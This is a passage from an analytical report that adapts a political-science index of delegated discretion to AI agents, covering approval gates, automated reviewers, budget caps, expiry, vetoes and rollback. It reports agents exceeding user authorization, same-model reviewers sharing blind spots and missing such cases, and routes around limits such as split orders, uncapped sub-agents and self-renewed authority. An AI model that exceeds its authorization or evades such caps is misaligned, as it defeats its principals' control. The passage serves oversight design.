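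Epstein and O'Halloran's reason for ranking executive approval lower applies at least partly to these reviewers. Anthropic trains both the agent and its reviewer, and its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the feature as Claude making permission decisions on the user's behalf. Officials with the same appointer tend to agree because the president chose people with similar aims, but two copies of a model may agree simply because they make the same mistakes. If an agent mistakes a shared database for its own, a reviewer with the same training may do so too.

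The published figures don't show how large this effect is. In a controlled test, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands, but the experimenters had planted those commands. An agent's own dangerous proposals are a harder test because the agent has already failed to recognize them as dangerous. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and an early version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The same version missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The difference is consistent with shared blind spots, but the two sets also involve different kinds of action.

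In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. The agent had presumably misjudged the user's consent in much the same way.

Different information can offset some of the similarity between an agent and a reviewer that share a model. Anthropic's reviewer did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tools. Huang and Zhou cite research showing that language models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and that critiques using tools outperform self-critique alone. An official in another agency also brings different information, so the comparison with a shared appointer holds best for a reviewer that has both the agent's training and its view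 of the situation. A direct test would give the same agent-proposed actions to reviewers from different developers and compare what each one misses. Until someone publishes such a test, the coder should mark a same-model reviewer as present and note the shared model, what the reviewer can see, and who wrote its criteria.

### "Always allow" as standing delegation

Many approval prompts offer more choices than yes or no. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, two programming agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, let users consent to a single action or give consent that lasts for a session or longer. If Congress resolved to approve every future decision of a certain kind, those decisions would no longer need its approval. "Always allow" works the same way, in that only the first action passes through a gate and the user permits the later ones without seeing them.

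Under the proposed rule, an action type has a gate only if each action needs its own consent. When consent to one action also covers later ones, the coder should treat the type as delegated without a gate from then on, even if the consent lapses at the end of the session. The category stays present as long as at least one other delegated type keeps its gate. If the purchasing agent's principal clicked "always allow" on the last gated type, f would fall from 7/14 to 6/14 and discretion would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. A narrow permission, such as one for running a code formatter, should have its own line so it doesn't remove the gate from every other command.

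Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which allows practically everything. Automatic review mode suspends such broad rules and keeps the narrow ones. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

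People who write rules in advance may still leave most decisions for later. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The third group chose "ask", which is an ordinary approval gate, for 114 of its 140 rules.

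That group also blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points below the people who approved each action and 14.5 points below the automated reviewer. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules. It does show that an approval gate can remain formally in place and still let most excessive actions through.

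Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a programming agent with one checkpoint for its plan and another for the finished code. Approval of a plan should count as a gate on the steps listed in it if software restricts the agent to those steps. Otherwise, the approver has approved only what the agent intends to do, and the steps themselves are delegated.

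### How often people are involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of human involvement cited in this section. It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the interface through which outside developers access Anthropic's models. A Claude model classified each call from its context, and about 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

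Anthropic treats the 73 percent figure as an upper bound because manual checks showed that the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The researchers also couldn't see reviews that customers carry out elsewhere, which would raise the figure. A human can be in the loop without approving an action, so 73 percent is not the share of calls that passed through a gate. The sample counts calls, which gives more weight to agents that make many of them, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. It covers only one company's models.

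Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The study also followed users of Claude Code, whose sessions Anthropic can observe from beginning to end. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Some of this increase may reflect people gradually changing a default they disliked, which at the time required them to approve every action.

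Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. This is reasonable, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. A power to interrupt does not count as an approval gate when coding constraints, because the action proceeds unless somebody steps in.

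### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. They evidently read some requests more closely than others, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

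Better evidence comes from testing whether people notice a planted dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own code. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to either of these factors.

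People do better when judging requests is their main task. With the least detailed display, participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, and Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach. These studies used different requests, so the percentages don't measure the effect of attention alone.

Fatigue also leads people to remove gates. User review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* might approve repeatedly out of habit or because they need to keep moving, so a long run of approvals is poor evidence that the principal trusts the agent.

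A tired approver still has the authority to refuse, and the index measures formal authority, so the coder should mark the gate as present. The coder should also record how many requests each approver receives in a day, the share approved, and the result of any planted test the firm has run. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous request would need, although most people call that guard safer.

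## Coding budget caps and expiry dates

A principal can limit an agent by capping what it may spend or by setting a date when its authority ends. Congress used each of these limits in half of the 257 laws, far more often than it required approval. Neither limit requires anyone to review the agent's actions as they happen, so approval fatigue doesn't weaken them.

A budget cap limits how much money or computation an AI agent may use, or how many actions it may take. An expiry date ends the agent's authority at a set time unless somebody renews it. Some caps and expiry dates don't count under the original rules, including a few that a principal might think of first.

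### The original rules and their exclusions

Under Epstein and O'Halloran's rules, a spending limit restricts how an agency may allocate money. For example, a law might cap the grant to any one recipient or the share of a project's cost that the government may pay. The total sum a law appropriates does not count as a spending limit. A time limit ends the agency's authority or restricts how long its decisions bind, but funding for a set number of years does not count as one. Both exclusions distinguish the agency's power to make decisions from the money it needs to carry them out.

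The coder should first apply these rules strictly. The coder can treat computation as money, because companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes.

| Limit on the agent | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most $50 per purchase | Spending limit | Restricts each allocation |
| At most $2,000 a month to any one supplier | Spending limit | Restricts the sum per recipient |
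| Refunds of at most 20% of an order's price | Spending limit | Restricts the share of cost |
| $10,000 a day in total | None | An appropriation, renewed daily |
| 5 million tokens a month in total | None | An appropriation of computation |
| Authority to buy ends on 31 March | Time limit | Ends the authority |
| Discounts granted by the agent lapse after 30 days | Time limit | Restricts how long a decision binds |
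| Prepaid credit lapses on 31 December | None | Funding for a set period |

A limit on the number of actions is harder to code. Dakota, whose software lets agents make payments within preset limits, points out in its documentation that capping the number of payments does not cap the total amount spent, so a limit of 200 purchases a day is not a spending limit by itself. A limit of six web searches per task can count as one if each search has a fixed price, because it then caps the money spent on one activity. Caps on deletions and other irreversible actions raise a separate question that belongs under reversibility.

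### Whether an overall cap should count

One reason to keep the exclusion is that a budget cap doesn't determine how the agent spends the money. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The consumer has approved the budget but not each choice the agent makes within it, so the agent could spend nearly all of it on the flight and book a terrible hotel.

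The index also leaves out the size of a limit. Nearly every deployment has some total spending limit, even if it is only the one on a company credit card, so counting these totals would lower most scores by about r/14 and give readers little information. That reason isn't decisive, because the full count also includes common platform defaults. But Epstein and O'Halloran left out appropriations when they coded laws, so counting totals would make the index's scores no longer comparable with theirs.

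The argument against excluding totals is that a total can stop an agent completely, sometimes when nothing else would. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill was $47,000, or nearly $4,300 a day. A cap on each call to the model would probably not have helped, because such a loop consists of many ordinary calls. A total of $500 would have stopped the loop on the first day, but the strict rule does not count that total.

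A cap on total spending also limits each purchase, since an agent with $3,000 cannot buy anything for $4,000. The same is true of an appropriation, but a principal can set an agent's cap for a single afternoon's task, and set it low enough to affect nearly every choice.

Totals matter more for agents than they did for short chatbot conversations because the amounts are larger. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati 2026) reports that runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens. In a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an organization for people who manage technology costs, 98 percent of practitioners said they manage spending on AI, up from 31 percent two years earlier.

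On balance, the main score should still exclude overall caps, because readers may want to compare it with the scores of laws. The coder should also publish a second score that counts an enforced overall cap as a spending limit, and state the cap's amount. For example, if none of the purchasing agent's seven categories is a spending limit, an enforced daily total leaves its main score at 0.30 but lowers its second score to 0.60 × 6/14 = 0.26. The two scores differ only for agents that have an enforced overall cap but no narrower spending limit.

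### How software enforces a cap

*Agent Contracts* describes a written specification for an agent's task that includes a budget for each resource and a maximum duration. For each resource, the amount used so far, c, must not exceed the budget, b. The contract ends as soon as one budget runs out, even if the agent has used little of the other resources.

Ye and Tan distinguish soft from hard enforcement. Soft enforcement is an instructed constraint, in which the software reports the remaining budget and relies on the agent to economize. They cite research showing that models often exceed tight budgets stated in a prompt. Hard enforcement is an enforced constraint, in which a monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent when a budget runs out.

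An agent can exceed even a hard cap on tokens. The software receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot stop the current one at the limit. If the cap is b tokens, the agent makes one call at a time, and no call uses more than m tokens, total use stays below b + m. With n calls running at once, the bound is b + n × m. A principal who needs a strict limit can restrict each call to m tokens and refuse a new one unless c + m ≤ b, where c is the number of tokens already used.

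In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it, an overshoot of 40 percent. If the monitor checked after every action, as designed, the last action must have used more than 16,000 tokens. The coder should still mark such a cap as enforced but record how far an agent can exceed it.

Their largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. Each pair attempted every problem twice, once with a contract and once without.

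| Measure | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | none | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Mean tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract reduced token use by 90 percent and its variance by a factor of 525. The token cap can explain little of this, because average use under the contract was only 7 percent of the cap. The limit on rounds and the messages about the remaining budget are more likely causes, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily have missed a real loss.

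The other three experiments were smaller:

- In 24 exercises in writing urgent crisis messages, contracts reduced token use by 23 percent with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.
- On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70 percent and ran out of time on 26 percent. Agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86 percent and ran out of time on 10 percent.
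- On 50 research topics, a coordinating agent divided a budget among three others and never allocated more than the total. The agent that used 56,000 tokens was in this experiment, so the perfect record concerns the amounts allocated. It does not mean that every agent stayed within its share.

The experiments used fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and the savings could be quite different with current ones. The timing problem doesn't depend on the model's ability, though, and will remain until providers let software reserve tokens in advance or cancel a call partway through.

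A cap on purchases avoids this problem because the price is known before payment. Software can add the price to what the agent has already spent and refuse the purchase if the total exceeds the cap.

### Caps per purchase, per day and per sub-agent

A low cap on each purchase can permit a great deal of spending. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend at most $50 per purchase and make at most 200 purchases a day:

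$50 × 200 = $10,000 a day

An agent with a $50 cap per purchase that can spend $10,000 a day can spend $300,000 over 30 days, and with no end date its total spending has no maximum. Under the strict rules, the coder marks a spending limit as present because of the $50 cap. A second agent with a total limit of $500 a day and no cap per purchase gets no credit, although it can spend only a twentieth as much per day. The coder should therefore record, next to the score, the maximum each agent can spend in a day and over its whole period of authority.

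The cap per purchase keeps a single mistake small, which the cap on total spending cannot do. An agent may be able to get around it by splitting an order, such as by buying $120 worth of paper in three orders of $40. The coder should therefore check whether the cap applies to each order or to everything bought from a supplier within some period.

Dakota's software tracks the cap for each payee separately from the cap on the agent's total spending. Dakota warns that a program that reads only the per-payee figures would schedule payments beyond the overall limit. Payments the agent has scheduled but not sent count against the budget for the period in which they are due. Without that rule, an agent could commit next month's money several times over while its recorded spending stayed at zero.

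Caps can also multiply when an agent passes work to others. If the purchasing agent starts five sub-agents to do the buying and gives each a copy of its limits, each can spend $10,000 a day, and together they can spend $50,000. If each sub-agent then hands its buying to five more on the same terms, the 25 buyers can spend $250,000 a day. The index score stays the same because the cap of $50 per purchase is present throughout.

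Ye and Tan address this by requiring the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. They suggest holding back a reserve of 10 to 15 percent and dividing the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. With a daily total of $10,000, a 10 percent reserve and equal division, each of the five sub-agents gets $9,000 ÷ 5 = $1,800, enough for 36 purchases of $50. Any budget a sub-agent doesn't use returns to a common pool for the others.

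In the second score, the coder should count an overall cap only if it limits the combined spending of the agent and its sub-agents. A cap per purchase still works when it is copied to each sub-agent, but every sub-agent must have it. If the agent can start a sub-agent without the cap, it can avoid the cap by delegating the purchase, and the coder should not mark the cap as enforced.

### Price limits and expiry in signed mandates

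Payment companies are beginning to write such limits into documents that the user signs. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Lumar (2026), a website analysis company, dated the transfer to April 2026. In late July it still classed adoption as early pilots, with no verified third-party production deployment.

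AP2's central document is the mandate. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase, which is an ordinary approval gate. If the user wants to leave, as with an instruction to buy some shoes once the price falls below $100, the procedure has three steps:

1. The user reviews a list of conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them. This creates an open mandate.
2. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that particular purchase with its own key.
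3. The merchant checks the purchase against the conditions on what the agent may buy. The provider of the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, checks the conditions on the payment before it releases them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, so a language model can't approve a price slightly over the limit. AP2's *Agent Authorization* treats any condition that the checking software doesn't recognize as failed. A price limit in a mandate is therefore an enforced constraint wherever the parties follow the standard.

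AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the conditions on payments and includes a sample mandate. The sample lets the agent pay one named merchant up to $200 and expires an hour after it is created. The agent uses it for a $199 purchase. Amounts are in cents, so the cap appears as 20000, which a coder could misread as $20,000. Elsewhere, the same page gives 100.50 as an example value for this field, although the field is defined as a whole number of cents.

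| Condition in the mandate | Coding under the strict rules |
|---|---|
| Maximum amount for a payment | Spending limit |
| Total budget over repeated payments | None, but counts in the second score |
| List of allowed payees | None; payments to anyone else leave the delegated share |
| Frequency and maximum number of payments | None |
| Latest date for the payment | Time limit |
| Expiry of the mandate | Time limit |

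The price limit and the expiry are both optional in AP2, so a coder can't mark either category just because a deployment uses AP2. The coder has to read the mandates or the template that produces them. For mandates that the agent will use alone, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

Some written conditions also go unenforced. Software can check a limit on one payment from that payment alone, but to check a total budget it needs a record of every earlier one. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a product that verifies AP2 mandates, records total budgets and frequency limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them. Another party, such as the wallet provider, may still enforce them. If nobody does, the coder should treat the budget like an instructed constraint.

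AP2's documentation describes a related weakness, in which a malicious or manipulated agent might use one open mandate to approve several purchases at once. With the sample mandate, three simultaneous purchases at $199 would each be within the $200 cap but cost $597 in total. AP2 requires the deterministic part of the agent's software to prevent this. Wallet providers and payment networks may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so the protection depends mostly on whoever built the agent.

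An agent may stay within every limit and still buy something the user didn't want. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticizes AP2 because its records can show what each party saw but don't help when the agent buys something its user hadn't approved. The companies that process the payment also need information about the user's instructions, which merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework that would let them see what a consumer authorized.

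### Credentials, mandates and runs

Several things around an agent can expire, but only some of them end its authority.

*AAP* (2026), a draft internet protocol for authorizing agents, uses one token to establish who the agent is and a separate, short-lived token to grant a particular capability. Short lifetimes improve security because a thief can use a stolen token only briefly. But if software fetches a new token every hour without anyone's approval, the expiry doesn't limit how long the agent keeps its authority. An expiring token counts as a time limit only if someone has to decide whether to issue the next one.

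A mandate with an end date is the closest counterpart to a statutory time limit, because the authority itself lapses. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes mandates that end with a task from standing mandates, which continue until the principal revokes them. A standing mandate counts as a time limit only if it has an end date. A mandate that ends with a task counts only if the task has a deadline, since an agent that never finished would otherwise keep its authority indefinitely.

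A run limit stops the software after a set time, such as 90 seconds or eight hours. Ferreira distinguishes shutting an agent down, which ends its operation, from revoking its mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal. Different parties may hold these powers, for instance when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. A run limit doesn't count as an expiry date if a schedule can restart the agent a minute later with the same permissions, because the agent keeps its authority. It does count if the principal grants authority for one run only, because the mandate then ends with the run.

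Suppose the purchasing agent uses a credential that renews itself every hour, works in runs of up to eight hours that restart each morning, and is authorized to buy until 31 March. The coder marks one time limit as present, because of the March date. An approval that lapses if unused is part of its approval gate and doesn't add a time limit.

The length of a time limit, like the size of a cap, does not affect the score. A one-hour limit and a ten-year limit each add one category, so the coder should note the length.

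### Automatic renewal

Many agents will have an end date that software extends automatically, as with a subscription. Under the proposed rule, a time limit counts as present only if the agent's authority ends when nobody does anything. To test this, the coder can imagine that everyone responsible for the agent goes on holiday the day before the end date. If the agent would still have its powers the day after the end date, there is no time limit.

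A notice reading "this authority will renew on 1 April unless you cancel" therefore fails the test. The principal has a chance to cancel, which is a different kind of control. Renewal after an automated check, such as a review of the month's error rate, also fails, because the agent keeps its authority as long as it passes. The coder should record the check separately, since it could still end the authority of an agent that performs badly. If the agent can renew its own authority, the date restrains it only as long as it chooses not to renew, so the coder should mark the limit as "instructed".

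Some automatic renewals have a final date. If software renews a credential every hour but cannot renew it after 30 days without a new decision by the principal, the time limit is 30 days.

A maximum number of uses does not limit how long an agent's authority lasts. For example, an AP2 mandate can allow monthly payments with a maximum of twelve. The monthly setting only requires a minimum time between payments, so an agent that buys once a year would make its twelfth payment eleven years after the first. The coder should mark a time limit only if the mandate also has an expiry or a latest payment date.

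## Coding vetoes and reversibility

A legislative veto lets an agency decide first and gives Congress a limited time to cancel the decision. The counterpart for an AI agent is a veto window, a period in which the principal can cancel an action that otherwise stands. Cancelling helps only if it can still change the outcome, so the coder has to examine the action as well as the principal's powers.

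### Decisions that stand unless Congress objects

Under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, the secretary of the interior may close large tracts of federal land to new mining claims for up to twenty years. *Yount v. Salazar*, a court ruling on one such closure, quotes the veto clause. The secretary must notify both houses of Congress no later than the day the closure takes effect. The closure ends after ninety days if both houses have adopted a concurrent resolution against it, which doesn't require the president's signature. In January 2012, the secretary notified Congress of a closure covering more than a million acres near the Grand Canyon. Congress passed no resolution within ninety days, so the closure stayed in force.

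Required approval has the opposite default. If the act had required Congress to approve each closure, the same inaction would have left the land open to new claims. Idaho's agency rules used to expire every year unless the legislature renewed them. In 2019 the legislature failed to pass the renewal bill, and the state's entire administrative code expired, as Seifter and Clinger (2023) recount in *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes*. Under a veto, the same failure to act would have left every rule in place.

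The federal legislative veto formally ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law required a detailed report to Congress on each suspension, and either house could cancel the suspension until the end of the following session. In December 1975, three days before that period ran out, the House of Representatives cancelled the suspensions for Chadha and five others without a printed resolution, debate or a recorded vote.

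The Court held that this was a legislative act, which required the agreement of both houses and presentation to the president. But it struck down only the veto, so the attorney general could still suspend deportations. In *National Mining Ass'n v. Zinke* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the 1976 land act the same way. It rejected the argument by opponents of the Grand Canyon closure that the void veto should invalidate the secretary's power too. On the index, each ruling removed a constraint and left the delegation ratio unchanged, so discretion rose.

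Congress continued to write vetoes into laws after the ruling. They appear in 12.4 percent of the earlier laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample and 17.5 percent of the later ones. The later laws are a small part of the sample, so the increase may be due to chance. *State Legislative Vetoes* (Martin and Huefner, 2024) describes some of the substitutes Congress adopted, such as requiring an agency to wait for a committee's approval or making its decisions subject to a joint resolution, which goes to the president.

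Martin and Huefner also note that agencies often adjust their plans when legislators threaten a veto. A veto can therefore matter even if nobody uses it, and Congress never used the one in the land act. An AI agent may not know its principal has a veto window, so the veto could lack this indirect effect.

Many states kept their own legislative vetoes. Seifter and Clinger counted 24 states with a veto over agency rules in their survey, last updated in December 2024. Legislators could reject a rule outright in fifteen states and suspend one temporarily in fifteen, with six states allowing both. About half of the outright vetoes required a vote of both houses, and a joint committee could exercise the others. No state let a single house reject a rule by itself, the kind of veto the House had used against Chadha.

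Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's legislative veto in July 2025. A committee of ten legislators had used the veto to block a ban on conversion therapy for more than three years, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II* (2024).

Most state vetoes apply only to rules that haven't yet taken effect, but eight of the 24 states in the survey let legislators act against rules already in force. An AI agent's principal can likewise stop an action before it takes effect or try to reverse it afterwards, though reversing it is often much harder.

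### When a right to cancel is empty

Reversibility is a property of an action and a veto is a right of the principal, so either can exist without the other. If an agent moves a file to a recycling bin and tells nobody, the action is reversible, but the principal has no reason to restore the file before the bin empties. If company policy gives a manager 24 hours to cancel any email the agent sends, the manager has a veto, but the recipient may already have read the message.

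Congress had less trouble with this because the decisions it could veto often changed only a legal status. Cancelling the Grand Canyon closure would have reopened the land to mining claims, with little lost in the meantime. A decision to allow mining would have been harder to undo once ore had been extracted. AI agents can send money, files and messages to outsiders within seconds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agent actions in its sample appeared irreversible, but a principal would most want a veto over those actions.

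Under the rule proposed here, a coder marks a veto as present only if at least one delegated action type meets four conditions:

- **Notice:** someone who can cancel the action hears about it in time.
- **Window:** the person has a stated period in which to cancel.
- **Authority:** the principal, or someone the principal has chosen, can cancel without the agent's consent.
- **Means:** a working method exists to withhold the effect or undo it.

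Martin and Huefner cite a shorter definition by Stephen Breyer, from before he joined the Supreme Court, which requires a delegation of power, an exercise of that power, and a reserved right to nullify the result. These elements are enough for a legal decision, which usually loses its legal force when nullified, but not for a payment that has already left the account. The proposed rule is therefore stricter than the original index, which is based on a law's text and could count a veto that no court would uphold.

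The coder should check whether the veto window opens when the action is taken or when notice of it is given. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, for example, Congress has 60 Senate session days from an action's submission to disapprove it. In January 2023 the Interior Department closed about 225,000 acres near Minnesota's Boundary Waters wilderness to mining for twenty years. The office of Rep. Stauber, who supported overturning the closure, says the department did not properly submit the order to Congress until 2026. The Senate voted 50–49 to disapprove the closure on April 16 of that year, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate* (2026). The president signed the resolution on April 27, according to London's *Trump just signed H.J. Resolution 140 into law* (2026).

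Because the president signed it, this was ordinary legislation and not a legislative veto. But the timing rule matters for agents too. If the window for cancelling an action opens when the action is taken, it can close before a late notice arrives. Starting the window at the notice keeps the action open to cancellation even when the notice is late.

The window must also be long enough for someone to respond. Congress had ninety days to cancel a land closure and about a year and a half to cancel Chadha's suspension. Software may hold an agent's message for only thirty seconds, and a window that short doesn't meet the requirement at night when nobody is on duty. The veto is still present if someone on duty receives the notice but doesn't read it, just as an approval gate is still present when the approver is tired.

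A general power to change the agent's permissions doesn't count as authority to veto an action. Congress can always repeal a law, and the index doesn't count that power.

Here is how the rule would apply to some of the purchasing agent's actions:

| Arrangement | Veto | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software holds an order for two hours, and the manager, who has been notified, can cancel it | Present | The order has not gone out |
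| The order goes out at once, but the manager receives notice and the contract allows free cancellation for a day | Present | The contract supplies the means |
| An email goes out at once, and company policy lets the manager cancel it within an hour | Absent | No means of undoing it |
| A deleted file stays recoverable for 30 days, but nobody hears of the deletion | Absent | No notice |
| A bank transfer goes out at once, and the manager can ask the recipient to return it | Absent | The means depends on the recipient |

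Adding a veto lowers the purchasing agent's discretion from 0.30 to 0.26 if its seven categories don't already include one. A coder who accepted the email policy as a veto would record that drop even though the manager couldn't unsend any messages.

### Delayed execution and staged changes

Delayed execution is the most dependable basis for a veto because nothing has to be undone. Software queues the action, notifies the principal and releases it when the delay ends. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding external actions in a staging buffer and checking them before execution reduced irreversible mistakes. This is good evidence that withholding actions helps, but much of the reduction may have come from the check, and a delay would presumably achieve little if nobody looked at the queue.

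The default again determines the category for queued actions and for staged changes, which the agent makes in a copy of the system before they go live. A staged change that goes live after a day without objection is subject to a veto, while one that waits for an engineer to merge it has an approval gate.

Delays can add up when each action depends on the one before. Twenty successive steps, each held for two hours, take at least 40 hours. Conditions may also change while an action waits, so that an order proposed at a good price goes out after the price has worsened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that guards against this by rejecting outdated proposals at execution.

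### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes three grades of rollback by what they repair:

| What goes wrong | What a rollback must do |
|---|---|
| The agent stores a false fact in its memory | Restore the agent's internal state |
| A task stops halfway through several steps | Compensate for the completed steps |
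| A payment or deletion has already taken effect | Undo the external effect |

The survey finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing external effects is rarer still. It also notes that the benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench test whether an agent acted correctly, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action. A high score on either is therefore not evidence that a deployment can undo an agent's actions.

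An "undo" button may rewind only the conversation, which does not reverse file writes or requests sent to other systems. In tests reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, checkpoints of the whole system, taken after turns that changed files or running processes, restored the local state where rewinding the chat had failed. *ChronoMem* (2026), which describes a version history for an agent's memory, warns that the rewind function in the ADK agent framework restores only what the session manages, not external systems. ChronoMem's own version history cannot restore external systems either.

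The environment and the agent's information have to match after a rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting an agent's information doesn't repair what its earlier actions changed, and that information kept from before a rollback may no longer be true. For example, an agent might still believe a folder is gone after the rollback has restored it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a separate record of the failed attempt so that the agent can use what it learned. Information from the failed attempt can also survive unintentionally in the session history, the agent's long-term memory or temporary data on the server that runs the model.

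A rollback can even cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security analysis that found five ways checkpoints and rollbacks fail across five agent frameworks. The analysts demonstrated a double payment, unauthorized forwarding of mail and a way around a malware check. A double payment could happen if the purchasing agent saves a checkpoint, pays a $50 invoice, and then returns to the checkpoint after an unrelated error. Its restored records would show the invoice as unpaid, so it would pay another $50. To prevent this, the software must keep a record of completed payments outside the checkpoint and block repeat payments.

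A snapshot counts towards a veto only if it captures the effect in question. The veto window can last only as long as the firm keeps the snapshot, so if the firm deletes snapshots after a week, it has no veto on the eighth day. The window may be shorter, because restoring a whole system also discards whatever happened after the snapshot. If the agent made one bad change on Monday and forty good ones by Friday, the manager may prefer to keep the bad one than lose the others. The coder should therefore ask whether the firm can reverse a single change, and whether anyone has tried it.

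### Compensating actions

When an agent's action has already affected something outside its own system, the best available remedy is often a compensating action, such as a refund, a returned order or a correction sent after a wrong email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus inverse actions, "if available", for everything the agent has done to other systems since then. Planarian, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. Its developers tested it in experiments, but it works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

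Both conditions become harder to meet as a task grows. If a task has 20 external effects and each compensating action independently succeeds 98 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is about 67 percent (0.98^20). A compensating action can also succeed without restoring the original position. For example, returning a $120 order with a 15 percent restocking fee still costs the firm $18.

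The coder should accept a compensating action as a way to undo an effect if the principal can insist on it, as with a contractual right to return goods, but not if it depends on the recipient granting a favour. The coder should also note any loss that remains. If only the agent can carry out the action, and it might refuse or fail, the coder should mark the veto as "instructed".

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for building standard ways to undo agents' actions, partly because agents can malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. It accepts that physical harm caused by a robot can't be undone, and that prevention or compensation may be more suitable there. It also warns that users who can rely on an undo may monitor their agents less carefully and shift the burden of their mistakes to whoever runs the undo service. A new veto could therefore lower an agent's measured discretion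 while its principal monitors the agent less carefully.

### Emergency stops

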